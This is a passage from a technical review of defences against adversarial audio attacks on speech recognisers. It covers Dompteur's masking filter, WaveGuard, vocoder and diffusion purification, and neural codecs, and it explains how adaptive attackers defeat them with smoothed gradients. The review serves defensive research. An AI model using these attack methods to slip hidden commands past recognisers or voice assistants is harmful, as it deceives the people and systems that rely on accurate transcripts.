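The researchers also gave filtered speech to the unmodified Kaldi, whose WER rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. Most of the rise came from unfamiliar input, because Kaldi had not been trained on spectra with holes in them. After retraining on filtered speech, the WER was only 6.50%, so lost information accounted for only about 0.6 points. The researchers conclude that ordinary recognisers rely heavily on sound that people cannot hear, but the result shows only that Kaldi is sensitive to such sound, not that it needs it. The retrained recogniser was much less affected by the opposite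 change. When the researchers gave the version with both filters speech that had not gone through the mask, its WER was 6.33% instead of 6.10%.

### An attacker who knows about the filters

To test Dompteur, Eisenhofer and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the system and set no limit on the added noise. When they ran their older hidden attack unchanged, it never succeeded, because Dompteur deleted the sound in which the attack hid its perturbation. They then built both filters into the attack's gradient computation.

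The attacker tried to make the recognizer transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". For each recording, the researchers ran the attack with four step sizes, for up to 2,000 steps each, and kept the successful attempt with the least noise. They measured noise by the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average of the ratios for each 16 milliseconds of audio. A negative value means the noise is stronger than the speech.

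| System attacked | Successes out of 50 | Average ratio in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, ordinary attack | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack hidden by masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, no margin | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, 9 dB margin | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | 0 | none |

With no margin, Dompteur did little more than stop attackers from hiding noise where people cannot hear it. The attack still worked on every recording and needed only 2.4 decibels more noise than the ordinary attack on Kaldi. Larger margins hindered the attack more. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend at least 12 decibels against an attacker with full access, which they say adds at least 1.82 percentage points to the WER on clean audio.

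The paper's headline figure is an average of 24.33 decibels of extra noise. This is the difference between 8.71 for the hidden attack on Kaldi and −15.62 for Dompteur with a 12-decibel margin, so it depends on only two successful attacks. The result with a 6-decibel margin is more reliable because it includes 46 successes. It shows a difference of 13.4 decibels, or about 22 times as much noise power relative to the speech.

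The band-pass filter contributed little of this protection. In a separate test without the mask, the attacker succeeded on 18 of 20 recordings with a band of 300 to 7,000 Hz and on 11 of 20 with a band of 300 to 3,000 Hz. The successful attacks were about equally noisy, at 7.8 and 7.3 decibels respectively, because the attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining frequencies.

Attackers can also hide commands in sound other than speech. With a 12-decibel margin, the attack on Dompteur succeeded on 5 of 50 recordings of birdsong and 3 of 50 pieces of music. With no margin, however, Dompteur was slightly easier to attack through music than Kaldi. All 50 attempts succeeded, compared with 45 of 50 for the ordinary attack on Kaldi, and the attack needed about 3 decibels less noise.

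### Why the failed attacks are weak evidence

Working attacks must exist at 14 decibels, even though the search found none. The attacker could add any amount of noise, and so could in principle have turned each recording into a clear voice saying "send secret financial report". Dompteur would usually have transcribed that correctly, since it still recognised more than 92% of words at this margin. Because the search missed these attacks, it may also have missed quieter ones.

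The mask makes the search difficult because it switches components on and off. Take again the frequency where a component must exceed 52 decibels. If it stands at 45, raising it to 46 has no effect on the output, and neither does raising it to 51. The gradient there is exactly zero, so an attacker who follows it never learns that going to 53 might help. The adaptive attack used this gradient as it stood:

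gradient at S = gradient at T × M,

where T is the filtered sound and M is 1 for components that the mask keeps and 0 for those it deletes. The formula also treats the mask as fixed, although loud sound added at one frequency would raise the threshold at others and delete more of the original speech. A determined attacker could replace the on-off switch with a smooth curve when computing the gradient, a standard remedy for gradient masking.

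The attack's success varied with step size, which supports this concern. On unmodified Kaldi, the ordinary attack succeeded on all 50 recordings even with the smallest steps. On Dompteur with a 9-decibel margin, it succeeded on 4 recordings with the smallest steps and 23 with the largest. At 12 decibels, it succeeded once with each of the two largest step sizes and never with the smaller ones. Large steps can jump over the region where the gradient is zero. The researchers report that the attack had converged after 2,000 steps, but a search can also settle where no small change helps. The noise figures are therefore upper limits on what a better attacker would need.

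In other respects the test favoured the attacker. The phrase was short, the researchers chose recordings on which the attack on Kaldi worked well, and they fed the audio directly to the recogniser instead of playing it in a room. In further tests, longer phrases generally required more noise. But the researchers acknowledge that 50 recordings and one phrase are still a narrow basis for conclusions.

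They also left out untargeted attacks, which they describe as fairly easy. A filter that makes it hard to insert a chosen command may do much less to prevent an arbitrary error. Kaldi is also an older, hybrid design, in which a neural network scores the sounds in each frame and a separate statistical model assembles them into words. Most current recognisers use one large network for both tasks and are trained on far more than 81 hours of speech, so the accuracy lost to the mask and the protection it gives could both be different for them.

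### What listeners noticed

Dompteur is meant to make attacks audible, so the researchers recruited 355 people online to rate the quality of recordings from 0 to 100. Everyone heard two sets each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the original, a deliberately bad version, an attack on unmodified Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12 decibels. Only two speech attacks had succeeded at 12 decibels, so the speech results come from those two recordings.

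Which version of the recording listeners heard explained about three quarters of the variation in their ratings, and the researchers conclude that attacks on Dompteur are clearly perceptible. They are very likely right for a 12-decibel margin, where the noise is many times stronger than the speech. But the statistic is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers all six versions, including the clean original and a deliberately bad one. Those two would have produced large differences in ratings even if attacks on Kaldi and Dompteur had sounded the same.

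The participants also had the original for comparison and knew that they were judging sound quality. A person at home might mistake the noise for a bad connection. When stored calls are transcribed automatically, there may be no listener, in which case an audible attack works as well as an inaudible one. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards forcing attackers to change the sound so much that people hear the hidden command itself rather than just noise.

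*DistriBlock*, which Dorothea Kolossa of the Dompteur team co-wrote, notes the same drawback, that attacks can still mislead the recogniser. It describes a detector that does not change the features but measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each piece of its output. Attackers who adapted to the detector also had to add much more noise. For one English recogniser, the average segmental signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27.9 to 2.0 decibels, although the attack still produced the target text every time. The recognisers and attacks differ from those in the Dompteur tests, but the change is about as large as Dompteur's headline figure. This kind of detector works without retraining the recogniser, and its mistakes are false alarms instead of wrong words.

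### Masking filters on newer recognisers

No published study seems to have repeated the attack on Dompteur with a smoother gradient, or to have applied its mask to the input of a large current recogniser. The closest later test is *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah and Raj, 2024). They trained Conformers, a widely used type of neural recogniser, on 960 hours of LibriSpeech, changing only the features and, where necessary, the network's input size. Their FreqMask features delete components below the estimated masking threshold, with no margin, and apply a cube root instead of the logarithm.

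They also tried gammatone features, with and without the mask. The frequency bands of these features imitate the response of the inner ear. Another design, DoGSpec, subtracts a wide gammatone band from a narrow one at the same frequency, so energy at neighbouring frequencies weakens the response. This imitates an effect in hearing called lateral suppression.

The table gives clean WER on the easier and harder LibriSpeech test sets, followed by the results of Qin and colleagues' masked attack on ten recordings. A low error against the attacker's text means the attack succeeded.

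| Features | Clean WER, easier set | Clean WER, harder set | Error against attacker's text | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 2.53% | 6.04% | 6.6% | 21.3 dB |
| Log spectrum without bands | 2.30% | 5.82% | 3.7% | 15.0 dB |
| FreqMask | 2.72% | 7.85% | 19.1% | 10.8 dB |
| Gammatone | 2.29% | 5.62% | 13.2% | 15.2 dB |
| Gammatone with mask | 2.46% | 6.32% | 7.4% | 10.1 dB |
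| DoGSpec | 2.50% | 6.17% | 0.0% | 8.6 dB |

FreqMask made 30% more errors than log-mel features on the harder set, but it also lacks frequency bands, so the two gammatone rows isolate the effect of the mask better. The mask caused 7% more errors on the easier set and 12% more on the harder one, close to the tenth that Dompteur lost with no margin. With the mask, the attacker needed about 5 decibels more noise.

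Shah and Raj suspect that FreqMask's high error against the attacker's text reflects gradient masking rather than strong resistance, because its deletions make the features jump abruptly, as Dompteur's do. DoGSpec gives more convincing evidence of resistance because the attack produced every target exactly and still needed the most noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.6 decibels, the noise has about a seventh of the power of the speech, and a listener would hear it easily. However, these results come from only ten recordings.

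In a larger test with untargeted attacks, DoGSpec again did best and log-mel features worst. The masked features did about as well as plain gammatone features and much worse than the log spectrum without bands, so the mask seems to have given little protection against this attack. The mask also made the recogniser less accurate in ordinary noise. On a collection of noisy and distorted recordings, WER for gammatone features rose 22.2 percentage points above the clean level with the mask and 20.0 points without it, possibly because background noise raises the threshold and the mask then deletes more of the quieter speech.

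DoGSpec is the most promising of these designs because it loses almost no accuracy on the Conformer and needs no more computation than log-mel features. With a larger recogniser, however, its WER on the harder set was 5.21%, compared with 4.78% for log-mel, and it was also slightly less accurate on TED talks and on Spanish. Shah and Raj also tested power-normalised features, without the final cosine transform of PNCC. These were designed for noisy conditions but did not do particularly well against the attacks.

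### Low-pass filters and slow features

A simpler approach is to remove the parts of the audio that change fastest. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, tested a low-pass filter at 7,000 Hz and slow feature analysis, separately and together. Both process the audio before the recogniser computes its MFCCs.

Slow feature analysis looks for the combination of its inputs that changes least from one moment to the next. Pizarro and colleagues applied it in five steps:

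1. Take each sample together with the next one, as a pair (x₀, x₁).
2. Add their squares and their product, which gives the five values x₀, x₁, x₀², x₀x₁ and x₁².
3. Rescale these into uncorrelated values that each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
4. Compute how much each value changes from one time point to the next.
5. Find the weighted sum with the smallest average squared change, and use it in place of the original audio.

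The rescaling prevents slow feature analysis from choosing a constant output, which never changes. Without the squares and the product, the method would roughly add neighbouring samples together in ordinary speech. At 16,000 samples a second, an 8,000 Hz tone alternates between positive and negative, so its neighbouring samples cancel, while a 500 Hz tone keeps more than 99% of its strength. The method thus weakens high frequencies gradually, whereas a low-pass filter cuts them off.

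The researchers trained small recognisers on spoken digits, with a vocabulary of only 11 words (one to nine, plus "oh" and "zero" for 0). They tested each on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked recordings and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Preprocessing | WER on clean speech | WER against the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 10.46% |
| Low-pass filter | 0.80% | 44.32% |
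| Slow feature analysis | 2.28% | 43.50% |
| Both | 2.21% | 94.14% |

The last column compares the output with the words the attacker wanted, so a high value is good. The recogniser returned the attacker's digits with about one error in ten without preprocessing, but returned almost none of them with both methods.

The error against the attacker's text does not show whether the recogniser returned the correct words. In one example, the speaker said "five seven" and the attacker wanted "eight six five". After either the low-pass filter or slow feature analysis, the recogniser returned "five five". The error against the attacker's text was 67%, but one of the speaker's two words was still wrong, so the defence had turned a targeted attack into an untargeted one.

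The low-pass filter seems to barely raise the error rate on clean speech, while adding slow feature analysis nearly tripled it. But Pizarro and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Their attacker did not account for the preprocessing, and the protection depended on that. When they attacked the model trained on low-pass speech but left out the filter at test time, the error rate against the attacker's text was only 11.78%. The model was hardly more robust, and the filter protected it by damaging a perturbation that had been computed without the filter. The same three researchers later wrote in *DistriBlock* that such methods become less effective once an attacker includes them in the attack. Dompteur's test of the band-pass filter without the mask suggests the same.

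A low-pass filter can fail even against an attacker who does not account for it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested one on a system that identifies which of ten people is speaking. Accuracy on ordinary speech fell only from 99.8% to 96.9%. Against an attack that sought the smallest change that would cause a mistake, the filter raised accuracy from 6.5% to 84.6%. Against attacks that kept pushing the system further towards a wrong answer, accuracy was 0% with or without the filter. A perturbation that barely causes a mistake is easy to disrupt, so testing a filter on such perturbations overstates how well it works.

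One test used a more recent speech recogniser, Whisper. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) used an attack that places a short burst of noise before a recording and makes Whisper return no text. On the smallest English version of Whisper, a low-pass filter at 7,000 Hz reduced the share of empty transcripts from 100% to 35%. The WER on untouched recordings barely changed, from 56.9% to 56.2%, but it was already so high that this result shows little about how filtering would affect an accurate recogniser. Filtering at 5,000 Hz, which removes more of the sound, left 55% of transcripts empty. Wong and Shen warn that they ran most experiments only once, on small samples. They did not test an attack computed with the filter in place.

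## Compressing or rebuilding the audio before recognition

A defender can also leave the recogniser unchanged and add a stage before it that reduces the audio to a compact representation, such as a mel spectrogram or the codes of a compressed file, and then rebuilds the sound from that. Speech is regular enough for a few numbers to describe it well, but a perturbation usually isn't, so the rebuilt sound may keep the words and lose the perturbation. Developers could try this with little effort, because the recogniser keeps its existing features and may not need retraining.

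A mel spectrogram is an odd choice of narrow representation, since most recognisers compute one anyway. If the rebuilt sound had exactly the same mel values as the original, a recogniser using the same frames and bands would return the same text, even if the recording contained an attack, so any protection must come from errors in the rebuilding. For the same reason, rebuilding should do little against distorted commands that work by matching the features of normal speech, such as those in Hidden Voice Commands. Studies of rebuilding have mostly tested optimisation attacks.

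### Comparing two transcripts

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) used rebuilt audio only to detect attacks. The system transcribes each recording before and after a transformation, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ by more than a set threshold. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same text both times, whereas an adversarial perturbation tends to stop working when the audio changes.

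The researchers tried five transformations. Three were simple: lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, rounding the samples, and weakening the highest and lowest frequencies. The other two rebuilt the sound from a description of speech.

Mel inversion computes 80 mel bands and then approximately reverses each step. It undoes the logarithm, estimates the strength of each tone from the bands, and uses an iterative algorithm to estimate the missing phase.

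Linear predictive coding (LPC) models the throat and mouth as a filter. It predicts each sample x(n) from the previous p samples,

x(n) = a₁x(n − 1) + … + a_p x(n − p) + e(n),

and chooses the coefficients a₁, …, a_p that make the leftover signal e(n) as weak as possible. WaveGuard used 20 coefficients and computed a new set every 12.5 milliseconds, so 20 numbers stood in for 200 new samples. It then replaced e(n) with random noise and ran the filter to produce speech, which would sound whispered.

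All five transformations worked against attackers unaware of the detector. On 100 recordings and their attacked versions, detection accuracy was at least 95% for three targeted attacks and between 83% and 92% for an untargeted one. Differences between the transformations appeared only when Hussain and colleagues attacked the detector itself, searching for perturbations that made both transcripts match the attacker's phrase. The table gives the average size of the largest change to any sample, on a scale where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767.

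| Transformation | Largest change to a sample | Peak level relative to the speech | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 81 | −45.3 dB | none |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 50% |
| Rounding | 215 | −36.7 dB | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 dB | 50% |
| LPC | 500 | −29.4 dB | 86% |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 50% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29.4 dB | 95.5% |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 50% |

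An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Filtering was almost useless, because the attacker needed hardly more noise than without a detector. The attacker needed changes about 30 times as large to defeat mel inversion as to fool the undefended recogniser, and a listener would hear them clearly. Much like Dompteur, the filter based on hearing thresholds, WaveGuard therefore leaves attacks possible but makes them noisy.

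A better search might find attacks that use less noise. With changes of up to 500, the attack on mel inversion made the recognizer return the target phrase from the untransformed recording in only 34% of cases. Without the detector, it had done so every time with changes averaging 81. The attacker now had two partly conflicting goals, but such a large drop suggests that the search was also working poorly. The adaptive test also covered only targeted attacks. An untargeted attack that produced the same wrong words in both transcripts would not trigger the detector.

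WaveGuard doesn't change the text that users receive, so it affects ordinary speech only through false alarms and delay. On an ordinary processor, mel inversion took 0.57 seconds per recording and the recogniser DeepSpeech took 2.54 seconds, although the two transcriptions can run in parallel.

### Rebuilding speech with a neural vocoder

A vocoder is a program that generates a speech waveform from a compact description. Neural vocoders learn to do this from recordings and produce much more natural speech than older algorithms. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) computed the log-mel spectrogram of each recording and rebuilt the sound from it with a vocoder called WaveGAN. They passed only the rebuilt sound to the recogniser. They tested DeepSpeech 2 and a newer recogniser, Espresso, on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, using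 Qin and colleagues' masked attack. In some versions they also added random noise to the recogniser's training data.

| Recogniser and defence | Clean WER | WER under attack | Error against attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, no defence | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| With vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| With vocoder and noise in training | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, also trained on rebuilt speech | 11.3% | 42.3% | 102.0% |
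| Vocoder and noise in training, adaptive attacker | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Espresso, no defence | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| With vocoder | 5.3% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| With vocoder and noise in training | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

The vocoder reduced clean accuracy mostly because DeepSpeech 2 had not been trained on rebuilt speech. Training on it cut the clean WER from 17.0% to 11.3%, close to the undefended system's 10.9%, so the mel spectrogram evidently keeps nearly all the information DeepSpeech 2 uses. Dompteur's accuracy also recovered after retraining.

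The results for Espresso are impressive against an attacker unaware of the vocoder, but Żelasko and colleagues did not test Espresso against an adaptive attacker, who computes gradients through both the vocoder and the recogniser, because this required too much computing. Under that attack, DeepSpeech 2 got almost every word wrong. The researchers still call the vocoder a useful countermeasure because DeepSpeech 2 did not return the attacker's text either. That would help a voice assistant, which might ignore a garbled command, but not anyone who needs a correct transcript. The failure to produce the target phrase is also weak evidence of protection, because the searches on DeepSpeech 2 ran for at most about 125 steps, whereas the attack on WaveGuard ran for 5,000.

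In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the mel spectrogram before the vocoder rebuilt the sound, a method they call mel-domain noise flooding. They used two vocoders, WaveGAN and MelGAN, and fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 on the output of each. The table shows results for an untargeted attack with a fixed limit on the total size of the perturbation. The MelGAN tests used 500 recordings and the WaveGAN tests 100, so each has its own baseline.

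| Defence | Clean WER | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (500 recordings) | 11.0% | 87.9% |
| MelGAN | 14.8% | 84.2% |
| MelGAN with noise | 16.0% | 52.4% |
| MelGAN with noise, attacker averages over it | 16.0% | 63.3% |
| None (100 recordings) | 12.7% | 85.6% |
| WaveGAN | 17.6% | 39.2% |
| WaveGAN with noise | 19.2% | 40.5% |

WaveGAN protected the recogniser, but MelGAN without added noise hardly did, which suggests that the mel spectrogram itself does not remove the perturbation. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because WaveGAN takes random noise as an extra input, so the attacker sees a slightly different gradient at every step. MelGAN gives the same output every time, and its protection came almost entirely from the added noise.

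An attacker can partly overcome this randomness by averaging the gradient over several runs. Averaging over only five runs raised the WER for MelGAN with noise from 52.4% to 63.3%. The researchers don't report the same test for WaveGAN, so its WER may also rise above the reported 39.2% under this attack.

The noise also has to suit the attack, and a defender doesn't know in advance which kind of attack to expect. Mehlman and colleagues measured how one kind of perturbation was distributed over the mel bands, found that it was strongest at low frequencies, and made their noise strongest there too. Against that attack, the shaped noise gave a WER of 52.4%, compared with 64.0% for evenly spread noise. Against an attack that limited the change to each sample instead of the total change, the shaped noise gave a WER of 65.6%, compared with 25.8% for evenly spread noise.

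### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little of the noise at a time. To purify a recording, the defender first adds random noise to drown out the perturbation. The model then removes the noise step by step, guided by what it has learned about speech. The narrow representation here is the noisy recording, in which only the stronger features of the sound survive. After n steps of adding noise, the recording x has become

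x_n = √(1 − v_n) · x + √v_n · z,

where z is random noise with a variance of 1 and v_n grows with n. For DiffWave, a public diffusion model for audio, v₃ is about 0.0006, so three steps add noise with a typical amplitude of 0.024 on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. If the attacker may change each sample by at most 0.002, this noise is typically about 12 times as large as the perturbation.

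In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this method, which they call AudioPure, on recordings of single spoken digits. The attacker knew the defence and computed gradients through the whole purification process. The table shows the share of digits recognised correctly.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
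| None | 100% | 1% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 1% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% |
| Purifying the waveform | 97% | 84% |
| Purifying the mel spectrogram | 99% | 71% |

This is among the best results for this kind of defence against an adaptive attacker. Averaging over the random noise barely improved the attack. But choosing among ten digits is far easier than transcribing a sentence, and a digit can remain recognisable after considerable damage to the audio.

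Purifying the features also worked less well than purifying the sound. Under an attack that limited the total size of the perturbation, accuracy was 49% with a purified spectrogram and 84% with a purified waveform. Wu and colleagues suggest that a spectrogram contains too little information for the model. If so, a defender should purify the audio before extracting features.

The right amount of noise depends on the attack. In a test with a shorter search, one step of noise worked best against changes of up to 0.002, giving 94% accuracy. Ten steps lowered accuracy to 67% because they also erased much of the speech. Against changes of up to 0.016, accuracy was 0% with one step and 69% with five. Newer methods set the amount of noise separately for each recording, according to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026).

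Whole sentences are much harder to purify. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024) applied DiffWave to 900 English recordings, each with a targeted attack on DeepSpeech. The attacker did not know about the purifier. Without it, the attack succeeded 71% to 94% of the time, depending on sentence length. Two steps of noise reduced that rate to zero. This means only that DeepSpeech never returned the exact target phrase, although the researchers describe it as a complete defence.

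The transcripts themselves were poor. For sentences of six to seven seconds, two steps raised the share of wrong characters from 13.9% to 35.2% in clean speech and lowered it only from 75.3% to 60.0% in attacked speech. With five steps, the two shares were nearly equal, at 52.5% and 55.6%. The DiffWave model, which Wu and colleagues had also used, seems to have been trained on spoken digits, which could explain why it damages sentences so badly.

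Kühne and colleagues also used the purifier as a detector, comparing transcripts before and after purification, as WaveGuard does. It caught at least 94% of attacks but wrongly flagged 19% to 24% of ordinary recordings. Checking a sentence of six to seven seconds took 8.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card, which is too slow for live speech.

A later test on a stronger recogniser showed a similar loss of accuracy. Nafez and colleagues, who proposed the training method TransferBreaker, applied Kühne and colleagues' purifier to a version of Whisper they had fine-tuned on Polish and Portuguese. They also tried CleanUNet, an ordinary speech-denoising program. They computed the perturbations on the public version of Whisper, without accounting for either program.

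| Defence | Clean WER, Polish | Clean WER, Portuguese | Attacked WER, Polish | Attacked WER, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 83.6% |
| CleanUNet | 10.9% | 14.2% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 29.4% | 51.8% | 54.4% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 15.1% | 24.2% | 21.7% |

The purifier more than doubled the errors on clean speech, and the recogniser still got about half the words wrong under attack. TransferBreaker did better on both clean and attacked speech. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the purifier, because TransferBreaker trains on perturbations much like those in the test, while Whisper apparently was not trained on purified speech, and retraining had made a large difference with the vocoder.

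Diffusion models built for longer recordings may also do less damage. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) mentions WavePurifier, which extends diffusion purification to longer utterances by working in several stages. The paper also warns that purification can erase the subtle traces that reveal synthetic speech. A bank that both transcribes calls and checks them for faked voices would have to run the voice check on the original audio.

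### How a defence can mislead the attacker's search

Gradient masking occurs when a defence looks strong only because it hinders the attacker's search for harmful inputs that still exist. Random noise can cause it, as in WaveGAN, and so can any step that rounds or selects, such as Dompteur's mask. For example, rounding to the nearest ten turns both 41 and 42 into 40, so the gradient there is zero.

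The usual remedy is an identity gradient. The attacker runs the real rounding step to get the output, but calculates the gradient as if that step had left its input unchanged. This works well for simple rounding because a large enough increase in the input increases the output.

An attack that uses the identity gradient can fail badly when the compression step chooses from a list of points in several dimensions. Suppose a compression program replaces every pair of numbers with the nearer of two stored pairs, A = (0, 0) and B = (10, 2). The input is (4, 0), so the program chooses A. The attacker wants to increase the second number in the output, which requires the program to choose B. The identity gradient points towards increasing the second number of the input, but that number would have to rise from 0 to more than 6 to make B nearer. Raising the first number from 4 to just over 5.2 would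 also make B nearer. If the attacker may change each number by at most 2, a search that follows the identity gradient fails even though a successful change exists.

A smooth approximation avoids this mistake by taking a weighted average of all the stored pairs, with larger weights for nearer pairs, instead of choosing the nearest one. Moving the input towards B increases B's weight a little, even before B becomes the nearest. The gradient therefore points mostly along the first number, which is the efficient direction. The attacker uses the approximation only for the search and then tests the result on the real program.

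In WaveGuard, Hussain and colleagues defeated rounding and filtering with the identity gradient, but it did not work against mel inversion or LPC. They then wrote versions of those two transformations through which they could compute more accurate gradients, and with enough noise they broke both. Testing with the identity gradient alone might have made mel inversion and LPC look unbreakable.

### Neural codecs and MP3

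A codec compresses audio and then rebuilds it. Engineers design conventional codecs such as MP3 and Opus, while neural codecs learn the process from data. Neural codecs look promising as a defence because they preserve speech well at very low bit rates. At 4.5 kilobits a second, they use about 1/57 of the data in an uncompressed 16-bit recording sampled 16,000 times a second.

The key step is residual vector quantisation. The codec's encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector (a list of numbers). The codec replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned table, or codebook, then looks up the remaining error in a second codebook, the error after that in a third, and so on. For example, if each vector were a single number, the first codebook might contain multiples of 10, the second multiples of 2 and the third multiples of 0.5. The value 27.3 would then become 30 after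 one codebook, 28 after two and 27.5 after three. The decoder rebuilds the sound from the sum of the chosen entries. The number of codebooks, called the depth, controls how much detail survives.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, at depths from 2 to 32 codebooks. They passed LibriSpeech recordings through each codec and then to either the second-smallest Whisper model or the base version of wav2vec 2.0, without retraining any of the codecs or recognisers. All the attacks were untargeted and had a limit on how much they could change each sample's amplitude, which ranges from −1 to 1.

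Without a codec, the clean WER was 5.25% for Whisper and 3.94% for wav2vec 2.0. Random noise of up to 0.001 had almost no effect on either, but an optimised perturbation of the same size raised Whisper's WER to 38.46% and wav2vec 2.0's to 10.06%. The next table shows the results of passing these perturbed recordings through the codecs. The attacker did not take the codec into account. The bit rates were about 4.5 kilobits a second, except for MP3, whose minimum is 8.

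| Codec | WER under attack, Whisper | WER under attack, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94% | 5.17% |

MP3 halved Whisper's errors but made wav2vec 2.0 considerably worse, because compression at such a low bit rate damaged the speech more than the attack did. The neural codecs helped both recognisers. They cannot have reduced clean accuracy by much, since wav2vec 2.0's error rate under attack with Mimi was only about 1.2 percentage points higher than its error rate on clean speech without a codec.

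In this test, the codec damaged the speech when it used few codebooks and preserved more of the perturbation when it used many. The WER often seemed to be lowest at an intermediate number. A developer might reasonably have chosen that number and considered the problem largely solved.

Prescott and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the codec. They first attacked 500 of the recordings using the identity gradient, averaged over slightly varied inputs. The table gives the results for two limits on the perturbation and, for comparison, those of the ordinary attack on the undefended recognisers.

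| Codec | Whisper, limit 0.005 | Whisper, limit 0.02 | wav2vec 2.0, limit 0.005 | wav2vec 2.0, limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary attack | 76.78% | 95.52% | 17.38% | 34.12% |
| MP3 | 59.15% | 107.46% | 21.50% | 30.14% |
| Opus | 21.87% | 55.08% | 21.85% | 46.97% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 7.10% | 24.66% | 6.93% | 18.84% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 7.03% | 16.09% | 5.66% | 14.23% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 7.04% | 23.15% | 5.22% | 13.52% |

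The neural codecs' apparently excellent results here are suspect. With EnCodec, Whisper's WER was 7.10% against an attacker who knew the codec and could change each sample by up to 0.005, but 10.53% against one who did not know the codec and could change each sample by only 0.001. The first attacker could have used any perturbation available to the second, so the search must have failed to find stronger perturbations that existed.

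The researchers confirmed this by measuring how much progress each search made towards its goal. The attack with the identity gradient made little progress even with large perturbations. When they replaced the choice of codebook entry with a smooth approximation, the search progressed much further on both recognisers. With small and medium numbers of codebooks and a limit of 0.005, this attack produced substantially higher error rates than the other two.

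The apparent best depth also largely disappeared under the stronger attack. The WER often stayed level or fell as the number of codebooks increased, although some combinations, such as DAC with Whisper, behaved differently. The best depth in the earlier test therefore depended mostly on the attack used, and a developer who chose it would have tuned the defense to the weaker attack.

Even the results of the stronger attack may understate what an attacker could achieve. Prescott and colleagues sharpened the approximation on one fixed schedule during the search, without tuning it for each codec and depth, and they say their results are not worst cases. However, they tested only untargeted attacks on two small recognisers, and making a recogniser output a chosen sentence despite the codec could be harder.

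### Why perturbations can survive compression

In a review of defences, *aaeCAPTCHA* (Hossen and Hei, 2022) had already noted that MP3 compression often increases errors on untouched speech, and that some attacks survive it by taking it into account during the search for adversarial audio.

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) also found that lossy compression is not a reliable defence against adversarial audio, in this case for language models that accept audio. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) identified the compressed representations inside neural codecs as an effective place to attack. Its experiments covered sound classification and speaker verification, but did not test compression as a defence or attack a system that transcribes sentences.

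These findings fit how codecs work. A codec removes perturbations in the part of the sound it discards, and an attacker who ignores the codec is likely to put much of the perturbation there. But the codec has to preserve the differences between words, so it must let some changes through, and an attacker who knows the codec can concentrate on those. Stronger compression lets fewer changes through but also removes more of the speech, as in the wav2vec 2.0 results with MP3.

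## Learning the features instead of designing them

If attackers exploit hand-written rules for extracting features, developers could have a neural network learn the features instead. Learned filterbanks already come close to mel bands in accuracy, but they replace only a few steps of the front end. Learned encoders replace much more of it and can have hundreds of millions of parameters. They come in three main designs, and people still choose some parts of each.

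| Design | Fixed by hand | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Network on log-mel input (Whisper) | Frames, Fourier transform, mel bands, logarithm | Everything after the log-mel spectrogram |
| Network on the raw waveform (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT) | Sampling rate, length and spacing of frames, training task | The filters and all later layers |
| Discrete speech tokens fed to a language model | Number of possible tokens, tokens per second, sometimes the log-mel input | The encoder and the list of tokens |

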